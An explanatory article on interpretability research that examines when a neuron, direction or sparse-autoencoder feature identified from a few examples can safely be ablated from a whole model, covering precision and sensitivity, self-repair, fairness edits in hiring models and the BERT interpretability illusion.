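# When a Unit Found in a Few Examples Can Safely Be Removed from a Whole Model

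## What it means to remove a unit from a model for all inputs

Interpretability research studies the internal computations of neural networks and tries to describe them in human terms. A unit is any part of a model that can be switched off on its own. If a unit appears to carry an unwanted concept, such as the gender of a job applicant, a researcher can try to repair the model by switching that unit off, and the model runs without it from then on. Researchers have removed units from image classifiers, text classifiers and large language models. They usually decide what to remove after looking at a small number of inputs, but the removal applies to all inputs, and most of the difficulty comes from that mismatch.

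### Neurons, directions and dictionary features

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. This list is a vector, x, in a space with one dimension per number. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token has its own activation vector at every layer.

Current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, whose attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a running sum to which each layer adds the outputs of its two blocks. Any later block can use what an earlier one added, so removing a unit in an early layer can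 change the computation in all the layers after it.

A neuron is a single entry in one of these lists, though usage varies slightly. Arora and colleagues use the word for the values inside an MLP block just before its last matrix multiplication, while Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use it for any coordinate axis of an activation space. Heads and blocks are much coarser units than neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models that each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and at least 229,376 neurons.

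A concept may not correspond to a single neuron. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, given by a vector u of length 1. The inner product ⟨x, u⟩, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far an activation x extends in that direction. Under the related superposition hypothesis, a network can encode more concepts than it has dimensions because it uses directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

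Researchers who already know which concept they want can find its direction from labelled examples, for instance by subtracting the average activation on texts about men from the average on texts about women. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions out of a very large stock. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, with the sum running over all the directions:

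x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation vector for one token. Each vᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, and these directions make up the dictionary. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of direction i on this input, and it is zero for nearly every i. The vector b is the same for every input. The error ε(x) is the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce. A dictionary feature is one direction vᵢ together with its strength fᵢ(x).

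In the standard design, the SAE computes each strength as fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ), with learned weights wᵢ and a learned offset cᵢ, so a feature stays at zero until wᵢ · x exceeds −cᵢ. Training minimises the squared size of the error plus a penalty on the total strength, which keeps most features at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For the much smaller model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues reported an error of 1% to 15% of the variance. Deleting a feature leaves the error term in place, so any trace of the concept in that term remains.

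Researchers still disagree about which unit to use. Crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated dictionary features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. Arora and colleagues, however, used a better method of scoring neurons and found that about 200 of them accounted almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. A description in these neurons is about as compact as one in SAE features, and it has no error term. Whole heads and blocks look like poor candidates for targeted removal. Li and Subramani measured how much a task's accuracy fell when they removed the set of components that mattered most for it, and how much it fell when they removed another task's set instead. Removing the task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more under one scoring method, and by 5.4 points more under the other.

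### Ways to switch a unit off

Ablation means removing a unit's contribution and letting the rest of the model run. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the unit to zero. For a neuron this means overwriting one number. For a dictionary feature it means subtracting the feature's term from the sum:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value. Some units are rarely near zero in normal running, and the later layers may then receive activations unlike any they met in training. Mean ablation instead sets the unit to its average, mᵢ, over some dataset:

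x′ = x − (fᵢ(x) − mᵢ) vᵢ

The average depends on the choice of dataset. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, used 20,000 samples and computed a separate average for each position in the text. They also tested resample ablation, which replaces the unit's value with its value on another, randomly drawn input.

If the unit is a direction u that came from labelled examples, there is no fᵢ(x) to subtract. The usual method is to project the direction out:

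x′ = x − ⟨x, u⟩ u

After this step ⟨x′, u⟩ is zero for every input. A milder variant sets it to a fixed value t instead, with x′ = x − (⟨x, u⟩ − t) u. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this variant to neutralise race and gender in language models that screened job applicants, with t halfway between the averages of the two groups. They first tried plain projection, which worked on two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint version kept those models working, although their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

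These formulas differ in how they affect inputs unrelated to the concept. If a feature has an average strength of 0.5 and a strength of 8 on a particular text, zero ablation subtracts 8vᵢ and mean ablation subtracts 7.5vᵢ, nearly the same amount. On a text where the feature is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation adds 0.5vᵢ. Projection alters any input with a component along u, and part of that component may belong to other concepts because directions in superposition overlap.

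Whichever formula the researcher picks, the same subtraction runs on every token of every input, regardless of the subject of the text or the purpose of the request. If a company removes a gender direction from a model so that it screens applicants fairly, the subtraction also runs when a doctor asks the same model about a drug whose dose differs between men and women.

### Local and global edits

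An edit to a model can be local, changing how it handles one input, or global, changing how it handles every input. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) drew this distinction in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* to set their method apart from the earlier one in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020).

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have specified, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues built one that grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact can overwrite that one value, and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the true concept values. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error in the grade,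 on a scale from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The correction applies only to that patient, and the radiologist can see the image when deciding. The model is unchanged for the next x-ray. Even so, Koh and colleagues caution that this kind of edit gives meaningful results only to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones. A developer can estimate the match on held-out data, but if that data is skewed, a model that relies on spurious correlations can still score well.

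Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to repair the model itself. They started from an image classifier and learned a vector for each concept from 50 pairs of images. They then measured how far each new image lay along each vector and trained a linear predictor on these scores. The predictor has a weight wᵢ for each concept and class, and they edit the model by setting wᵢ = 0. In one test, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but none of the test pictures of tables did. The dog is a spurious cue, which means it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to use. They therefore set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

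Over ten cases of this kind, the deletion raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and to 75.0% when Yuksekgonul and colleagues also scaled up the remaining weights to compensate. Further training reached 85.9% but required images from the test setting, which the deletion did not. The same edits helped less in a second version of the model, where a side channel carried information past the named concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that this channel still held information about the deleted concept. The error term of an SAE can likewise hold information about a deleted unit.

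The table edit is global in that it applies to every picture, but it changes only one class, and "dog" still counts towards the others. A later paper, *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), addresses removing a faulty or spurious concept from the whole model. It approximates the model that would have resulted if the training data had never contained labels for that concept. Ablation inside a language model also has a broad effect, because all the later layers work from the altered activations.

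### Why people want global edits, and what they must assume

A global edit is attractive mainly because it can work without retraining or new labelled data, and sometimes the right data does not exist. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label exactly as well as profession did. A model cannot learn from such data, however much there is, which of the two its developers meant. They found 67 dictionary features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy, judged 55 irrelevant to the task and deleted them, which removed most of the dependence on gender.

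Karvonen and Marks found that written instructions against discrimination worked in simple tests of hiring decisions but failed once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Their edit, applied at every token position and in every layer, brought the difference below 2.5% in every setting they tried. Developers have begun to offer this kind of control as a product feature. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter language model in which users can suppress a chosen concept without retraining. The company presents this as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples.

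All of these edits depend on an auditor, who may be a person or a model, judging what a unit stands for, usually from a few examples. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with text from the 20 inputs that activated it most strongly, though they also checked some features on about 1,000 activations. Marks and colleagues read the contexts where a feature activated most strongly and looked at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it.

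Figures from Templeton and colleagues illustrate how little of a feature's activity 20 inputs can cover. About 65% of the features in their largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Of the roughly 12 million live features that remain, fewer than 300 are active on an average token, so the average live feature is active on at most about one token in 39,000. Over a billion tokens of use, that comes to as many as 25,000 activations. Zero ablation deletes the feature's contribution on all of them, including the weak ones.

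The auditor has to extrapolate to those other activations. The edit is safe only if the unit represents the same concept and plays the same role across the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs the model receives in use. If the auditor has misread the unit, a local edit spoils one prediction, where the person who made the edit can notice it, but a global edit repeats the error wherever the unit is active, on inputs the auditor may never see.

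This kind of extrapolation can succeed. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a simple synthetic dataset in which names and other explicit signals revealed race and gender. They then applied the edit to real résumés without names, where the only hint of race was membership in a college's alumni network, and the bias shrank there too. However, they checked only hiring decisions and MMLU scores, and a general-purpose model receives many requests that resemble neither.

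## When a unit means the same thing on every input

A unit has concept consistency if it represents the same concept and has the same function across a distribution of inputs, D. The definition has to specify D because a unit that tracks flattery accurately in business email may also be active on love poems, which matters for an edit only if the model will receive love poems. For a global edit, D is the deployment distribution.

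### Precision and sensitivity

An auditor can check a unit's name by measuring its precision and sensitivity. Precision, P(concept | unit active), is the share of the unit's activations in D on which the named concept is present. Sensitivity, P(unit active | concept), is the share of concept-containing inputs in D on which the unit is active. A dictionary feature counts as active when its strength is above zero, but for a plain direction the auditor has to choose a cut-off.

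A name can score well on precision and badly on sensitivity, or the reverse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with pictures of six animals: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the name "pet" has perfect precision and perfect sensitivity. "Animal" also has perfect precision, but its sensitivity is 50% because the neuron is inactive on three of the six animals. "Dog" has perfect sensitivity but a precision of 67%. Deleting this neuron to remove "animal" would have no effect on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, and deleting it to remove "dog" would also affect the cat. The most common check is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the name fits. As the paper points out, this measures only precision, the share of active inputs that contain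 the concept, so a name that is too broad can score perfectly.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to see whether each was active when its supposed concept was present, and whether the concept was present when the neuron was active. GPT-4 had written an explanation of each neuron, and by its own scoring these explanations were among the best 0.6%. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that contained the concept, and the concept was present in only 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron. (These figures are the explanation's precision and recall, respectively, as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday", and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

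Scores like these could reflect a bad explanation or an unreliable unit. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using explanations. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a dictionary feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The language model's writing probably didn't cause these failures, because human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Tian and colleagues had already discarded rare features and features that were inactive on shortened versions of their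 own examples, so the share of insensitive features in the whole dictionary may be higher. An auditor who reads only activating examples can't notice the problem, because those examples exclude every text on which the feature is inactive.

### Effect consistency

Precision and sensitivity describe when a unit is active, but not how the rest of the model uses it. To measure that, an auditor can divide D into kinds of input, such as emails, medical questions and computer code. For each kind g, let Δ_g be the average change in the model's output when the auditor ablates the unit. Effect consistency is high when the values of Δ_g are close together. Each Δ_g may be a single number, such as the fall in the probability of a flattering word, or a list of changes to the logits, the scores a language model gives to every possible next token.

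Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared such lists. They removed the same dictionary feature in up to 64 contexts, scaled each list of logit changes to length 1, and averaged the inner products over all pairs of contexts:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ_{i≠k} ⟨vᵢ, vₖ⟩

Here n is the number of contexts and vᵢ is the scaled list for context i. C equals 1 if removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. It falls towards 0 as the pushes diverge, and a clearly negative value means many of them oppose each other.

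Hoang and colleagues applied this and several related tests to pretrained SAEs of three existing designs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. One group of features helped the model recall which country a city is in, a kind of fact that stays the same from prompt to prompt. Even in this group, a single shared direction of effect was very rare, appearing in 5 of 7,715 features for one design, 14 of 1,167 for another and 6 of 1,750 for the third. Between 14% and 36% of features showed some looser structure, usually a handful of directions, and most showed no clear structure.

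This standard is too strict in one respect. A feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt will raise the score of "apple" in one context and "car" in another. The feature does the same job in both, although the logits differ. Of 239 features linked to copying, rule-following and translation, only three had a single direction of effect. Yet when Hoang and colleagues removed nine of these features together, accuracy on one task fell from 100% to 18%, while removing nine comparable features left it at about 94%. An auditor planning a deletion therefore needs an output measure that fits the purpose of the edit, such as whether the reply still answers the question. These figures come from one layer of one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

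An average over all inputs can hide differences between kinds of input. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) therefore scores a concept's direction separately on held-out inputs of the kind it came from and on inputs of other kinds. A good score on the original kind does not justify a global edit if the score on the other kinds is poor.

Philosophers similarly distinguish the information a state carries from the use a system makes of it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2026) sort theories of representation partly by whether they require actual use. Under Harding's 2023 criteria, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises them, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the system uses that information to perform a particular task. The 2025 paper objects that tying representation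 to a task makes such claims less general. This restriction is useful for a global edit because the auditor must check other tasks before assuming that a finding applies to them.

### An invented example: the flattery unit

In this invented example, a company runs a writing assistant and wants it to stop producing flattery. Of 1,000,000 request-reply pairs, 30,000 contain flattery. An auditor finds a "flattery" unit that is active on 18,000 of these 30,000, on 2,000 condolence letters, and on nothing else.

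precision = 18,000 / (18,000 + 2,000) = 90%

sensitivity = 18,000 / 30,000 = 60%

If the company sets the unit to zero, it alters 2,000 condolence letters that contained no flattery, because the unit's precision is 90%. The edit also doesn't remove the flattery that occurs on 12,000 requests while the unit is inactive, which are 40% of all requests with flattery.

Few readers will notice the ablation if the unit contributes one warm adjective to a condolence letter, but the letters will read as cold if the unit controls whether they respond to the reader's grief at all. High effect consistency would not prevent this, because the ablation could remove the same warm phrases from a sales pitch and from a condolence letter.

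Now suppose that condolence letters become ten times as common, perhaps because a chain of funeral homes signs up, and that they displace only requests on which the unit was inactive. The unit is active on 20,000 letters, and its precision is

18,000 / (18,000 + 20,000) ≈ 47%

Nobody has touched the model. Sensitivity is still 60%, and a test on last year's requests would still give a precision of 90%. But more than half of what the edit now alters is condolence. In general, if p is the share of requests with flattery, s the unit's sensitivity, q the share of condolence letters and r the fraction of those letters on which the unit is active, then

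precision = sp / (sp + rq)

The model's weights help determine s and r, but p and q depend entirely on who uses the model and for what. A company can therefore measure precision correctly before an edit and find a few months later that it has changed.

Renaming the unit "flattery or condolence" would make its precision 100% both before and after the funeral homes arrived. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a mental symbol that dogs cause, and that foxes sometimes cause in poor light. The symbol could mean "dog" and be wrong about the foxes, or it could mean "dog or fox" and always be right. The causes alone do not determine which reading is correct. One proposed answer is that only causes under normal conditions, such as good light, fix the meaning. Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that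 even if the symbol means "dog" in good light, it does not follow that it means "dog" in bad light.

An auditor faces the same gap between inspected inputs and deployment, but does not need to solve the philosophical problem. The company wants to remove flattery and keep condolence, and deleting the unit removes some of both, whatever the unit is called. The auditor should therefore compute the unit's precision for flattery.

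### Monosemanticity, robustness and reproducibility

Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Monosemanticity is close to high precision, and auditors usually judge it from activating examples. It implies little about sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found 82 features that were easy to interpret but inactive on at least half of the matching texts. Monosemanticity also implies nothing about a unit's effects, because later layers can use the unit differently in code and in conversation even if it responds to the same concept in both.

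Robustness concerns what happens when someone changes an input slightly, for example by adding a typing error or a few characters chosen to fool the model. The flattery unit might be perfectly robust, staying active on every condolence letter however it was rephrased, and still be inconsistent. A unit can also be consistent on ordinary requests but fail when someone attacks the model. If attackers are among the model's users, their inputs belong in D, and consistency then requires some robustness too.

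Reproducibility is a property of the method that finds the units. *Position* (2025), a paper on SAE training, uses "feature consistency" to mean that independent training runs arrive at equivalent sets of features. A feature could reappear in every run and still respond to both flattery and condolence each time.

### The argument for deletion in five premises

Someone who reads a few examples and then deletes a unit everywhere is relying on an argument with five premises:

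1. The inspected examples share a concept.
2. That concept is present wherever the unit is active in deployment.
3. Ablation removes the concept's contribution and nothing else.
4. The contribution is unwanted wherever it occurs.
5. The rest of the model neither depends on the unit nor replaces it.

If the inspected examples do not share a concept, the auditor has named a pattern that is not there, and the effects of deleting the unit cannot be predicted. If they do share one but the unit is also active on inputs without it, the deletion causes the damage seen in the condolence letters. Reading the examples correctly does not rule this out, and how much a given number of examples can rule out is a question of sampling. Low sensitivity violates none of the five premises, because they concern inputs where the unit is active. It makes the deletion incomplete, and the danger is that the company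 believes it has solved the problem.

The premise about ablation can fail even if the unit tracks its concept perfectly. Directions overlap, so subtracting one can take away part of another. The replacement value also matters more than it seems to. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied units that carry a language model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They paired each statement with a near-identical one of the opposite truth value and expressed any replacement value v as a dose:

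λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the unit's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, a dose of 0 removes exactly the part that separates true from false, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its value on the partner. Zero ablation sets v = 0, so its dose is 2m/Δ, which varies from pair to pair. If a unit has the value 6 on a true statement and −6 on its false partner, then m = 0, so the dose is 0 and ablation removes only the part that separates true from false. If the values are 6 and 2, then m = 4, Δ = −4 and the dose is −2, so the later layers receive a stronger sign of falsehood than they would from a real false statement. The dose also varies under mean ablation, because it sets the unit to the same average for every pair.

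The last premise can fail in two ways. The rest of the model may need the unit for other work, which is probably why the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers when Karvonen and Marks projected out race and gender directions. Other units may also make up for the loss, so that the unwanted behaviour partly survives. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual attention heads, though the repair was imperfect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Compensation restored 0.97 logits of the model's preference for the right answer, and 0.51 of that came from changes in other heads and MLP blocks.

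Testing units one at a time does not reliably reveal the substitutes, because a substitute can seem unimportant until the unit it backs up is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When it ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When it first removed the three main heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much each one's importance grew, the figure was 94%.

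Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backup units switch on when the main unit is deleted. They tested 81 units downstream of the ones that carry the true-or-false verdict, and in 68 of them the contribution to the verdict changed roughly in proportion to the dose. They call 52 of these counterweights, because they oppose the verdict signal more strongly as it grows. Deleting the main unit reduces this opposition, which looks like repair. This account is more precise than the backup explanation, and it holds at doses the researchers had not used to fit it. Under either account, someone deleting a unit can expect the output to change by less than the unit's own contribution would suggest.

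A concept can also survive the removal of a unit because other active units carry it too. An auditor should distinguish this redundancy from low sensitivity, in which the unit is inactive on some inputs that contain the concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single dictionary feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, and attributes this to several features contributing to the same behaviour. Deleting more of them might help, but each feature has its own precision, and deleting it causes its own collateral damage.

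### Consistent meaning and consistent relevance

Suppose a unit passes every test so far. It is active exactly when a person's sex is at issue, ablation removes it cleanly, and nothing replaces it. Deleting it can still be wrong, because its contribution may be wanted on some inputs.

In hiring, the case for deletion is strong. An applicant's sex is irrelevant to almost any job, yet language models take it into account. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that they favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. Wherever Karvonen and Marks found bias, it also favoured women and Black candidates, and it never appeared in the models' written reasoning. An employer who cannot see the bias in a model's explanations has good reason to want the information removed.

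Drug dosing, by contrast, can depend on the patient's sex. The FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013), a safety notice from the US drug regulator, recommended lower bedtime doses of the sleeping drug zolpidem because some patients still had enough in their blood the next morning to impair driving. For the extended-release form, the FDA recommends that women start on 6.25 mg and men on 6.25 or 12.5 mg. A model needs to represent the patient's sex to apply that rule.

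The rule is open to dispute. *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, a South Korean study, cites an analysis in which women cleared the drug more slowly but had no more adverse reactions than men, and notes that no other country had yet followed the United States. But the argument applies to other drugs too. According to *Redesigning medicine*, a review of sex differences in treatment, 76 of 86 evaluated drugs showed higher pharmacokinetic values, such as blood concentration, in women. A doctor who asks a model about prostate cancer or pre-eclampsia also needs an answer that accounts for which patients can have the condition.

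The language model OLMo-7B-Instruct seems unlikely to separate medical sex cleanly from occupational gender, with one unit for each. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) took the activation that the model produces at the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer. They amplified it fivefold and inserted it, at the same layer, into sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers whom the model had been calling "she". The pronoun changed to a male one in 25 of 26 sentences, so a signal from a purely medical context also affects the gender the model gives to workers. This evidence is limited because the researchers inserted the output of a whole MLP block, well above its natural strength, and because a signal that can change a sentence when someone adds it is not always one the model needs.

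The unit in this case has a consistent meaning but not consistent relevance. One can estimate how consistent its meaning is by measuring activations and effects, since this is a fact about the model and D. Relevance also depends on what each task requires, which measuring activations cannot determine, so someone has to decide for each task in D whether the model should use the concept. Karvonen and Marks carefully describe their aim as neutralising the influence of race and gender on decisions such as interview recommendations, and do not claim to have removed the concepts from the model altogether.

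The same distinction appears in research on fairness. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fair treatment sometimes means ignoring group differences and sometimes means recognising them, and that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination. It suggests that developers tend to prefer ignoring differences partly because this is technically convenient and lets them leave out social context. Deleting a gender unit from a whole model is appealing for the same reasons.

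A developer can't always avoid the problem by restricting the edit to one subject, either. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) compares the question of whether there should be initiatives to raise the number of sewing machine operators from particular social groups with the same question about university and college teachers. The paper argues that a model should treat all groups alike in the first case, where it sees no relevant history of under-representation, and should take group differences into account in the second. Readers may disagree about either occupation, but if the answer depends on the facts of the occupation, the model needs to keep the concept for some employment questions and ignore it for others.

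## Why the strongest examples can suggest the wrong meaning

A unit's top-activating examples are the inputs in a dataset that activate it most strongly. If most of them are about songs, an auditor will probably conclude that the unit stands for songs. That conclusion is wrong if the examples are similar because of the dataset rather than the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) were the first to show clearly that this happens, using one model and four collections of text.

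### A neuron with three apparent meanings

BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns text into vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave it 624,712 sentences: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final layer's activation at a special marker that BERT places at the start of the text. This vector is commonly used to summarise the whole sentence, and they called each of its 768 entries a neuron.

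Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among the question-answering passages from Wikipedia, it was most active on sentences that opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940 or a football club entering talks about a new stadium. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. An auditor who had seen only the Quora questions might have deleted neuron 221 as a "song title" unit, which would also have altered BERT's vectors for wartime history.

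To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose neurons at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, ranking sentences by their inner product with a random vector. As a control, they also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, which could be a topic, phrase or sentence form shared by at least three of the ten sentences. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether it was top-activating or random.

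| Kind of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so the patterns they found elsewhere were mostly real. But random directions, which nobody has reason to think the model uses, produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit stands for anything. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the study reports no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage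 points either way, but the gap between both of them and random sentences is too large to be chance.

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average is probably based on only a few neurons, since the 25 neuron sets were spread over the four corpora, with five to eight in each. An annotator could also report several patterns in one set, so 2.5 patterns do not always mean 2.5 incompatible names.

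### Why convincing patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to the annotators.

Each dataset covers a narrow slice of English. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from by looking at its vector, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of the space. To see how this affects the top examples, let m be the average vector of one corpus and split the activation of a sentence x along a direction u into two parts:

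⟨x, u⟩ = ⟨m, u⟩ + ⟨x − m, u⟩

The term ⟨m, u⟩ is the same for every sentence in the corpus, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The top examples show only how sentences in this corpus differ along u, and in another corpus the differences may concern something else. A cut-off on activation strength would often fail to separate the two meanings. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations of the same neuron in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases.

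Separate regions explain why the pattern changes between corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the existence of a pattern to local coherence, which means that sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will often be neighbours, so they will resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, they compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the whole corpus, and scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for directions that the annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). Both averages are low, and when each corpus was tested separately, only the Quora questions and the novels gave a p-value below 0.05. Local coherence probably contributes, but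 these scores don't establish the paper's claim that it is the primary source of the patterns.

A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most atypical 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. Many of these sentences contain nested quotation marks, as the song questions for neuron 221 do. That neuron may therefore seem to respond to songs partly because those questions are unusual enough to lie at the edge of the space. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most atypical 1% or 10% of sentences.

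The six annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 in 25 sets. An auditor working alone cannot notice such a tendency.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which sentences with the concept become more and more common, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept has a direction with this meaning only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A local concept has no such direction. For example, sentences about mathematics may form a cluster without there being any line along which they become steadily more common.

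Deleting a direction everywhere makes sense only if its concept is global. If the concept is dataset-level, the deletion removes it from the kind of text the auditor read but removes something else from other text. If the concept is local, the direction just happened to pass near a cluster, and the auditor would have given other directions the same name. The top ten sentences from one corpus can look the same in all three cases.

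Bolukbasi and colleagues used the presence of particular tokens as a stand-in for global concepts. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted a token in each. They called the neuron-token pair monotonic if the count rose or fell steadily through all five. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. They tested 915 tokens that each appeared at least 100 times in every corpus.

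In any single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of pairs were monotonic. Five counts can fall in 5! = 120 orders, and two of these are monotonic, so chance alone would give 2/120, or 1.7%. Only 1.9% of pairs were monotonic in all four corpora. That looks like the chance rate, but 1.7% is the chance rate for one corpus. If the four orders were random and independent, the rate for all four would be

(2/120)⁴ ≈ 0.00000008

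or about one pair in 13 million. There are about 700,000 pairs, so chance should produce none, and the study found roughly 13,000.

A stricter baseline is how often the high rates within each corpus would coincide if the corpora were unrelated. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.5%, about a quarter of what the study found. The pairs also tended to move in the same direction in every corpus. The count rose in all four corpora or fell in all four for 1.6% of all pairs, compared with about 0.06% expected from unrelated corpora. BERT therefore does have some global directions.

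But only 6% to 8% of the relationships that an auditor could find in one corpus held in all four. Those that did mostly involved punctuation and common words. The quotation mark was monotonic for 125 neurons, "can" for 120 and "is" for 99. Sentence length may explain some of this, because longer sentences contain more of every common word. If 125 of 768 neurons follow quotation marks, deleting one of those neurons will not remove the information.

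### What the top of the ranking leaves out

Even within one corpus, the strongest examples can misrepresent a unit, because they are by definition unusual. Suppose a unit is active on 100 song questions, with strengths between 8 and 10, and on 10,000 dated events, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 8. An auditor who reads the top 20 examples will see only songs, and would have to read past the hundredth to see a dated event. But dated events account for 99% of the unit's activations and about 98% of the total strength that zero ablation would remove. (The average strengths are 9 for songs and 4 for dated events, which gives totals of 900 and 40,000.)

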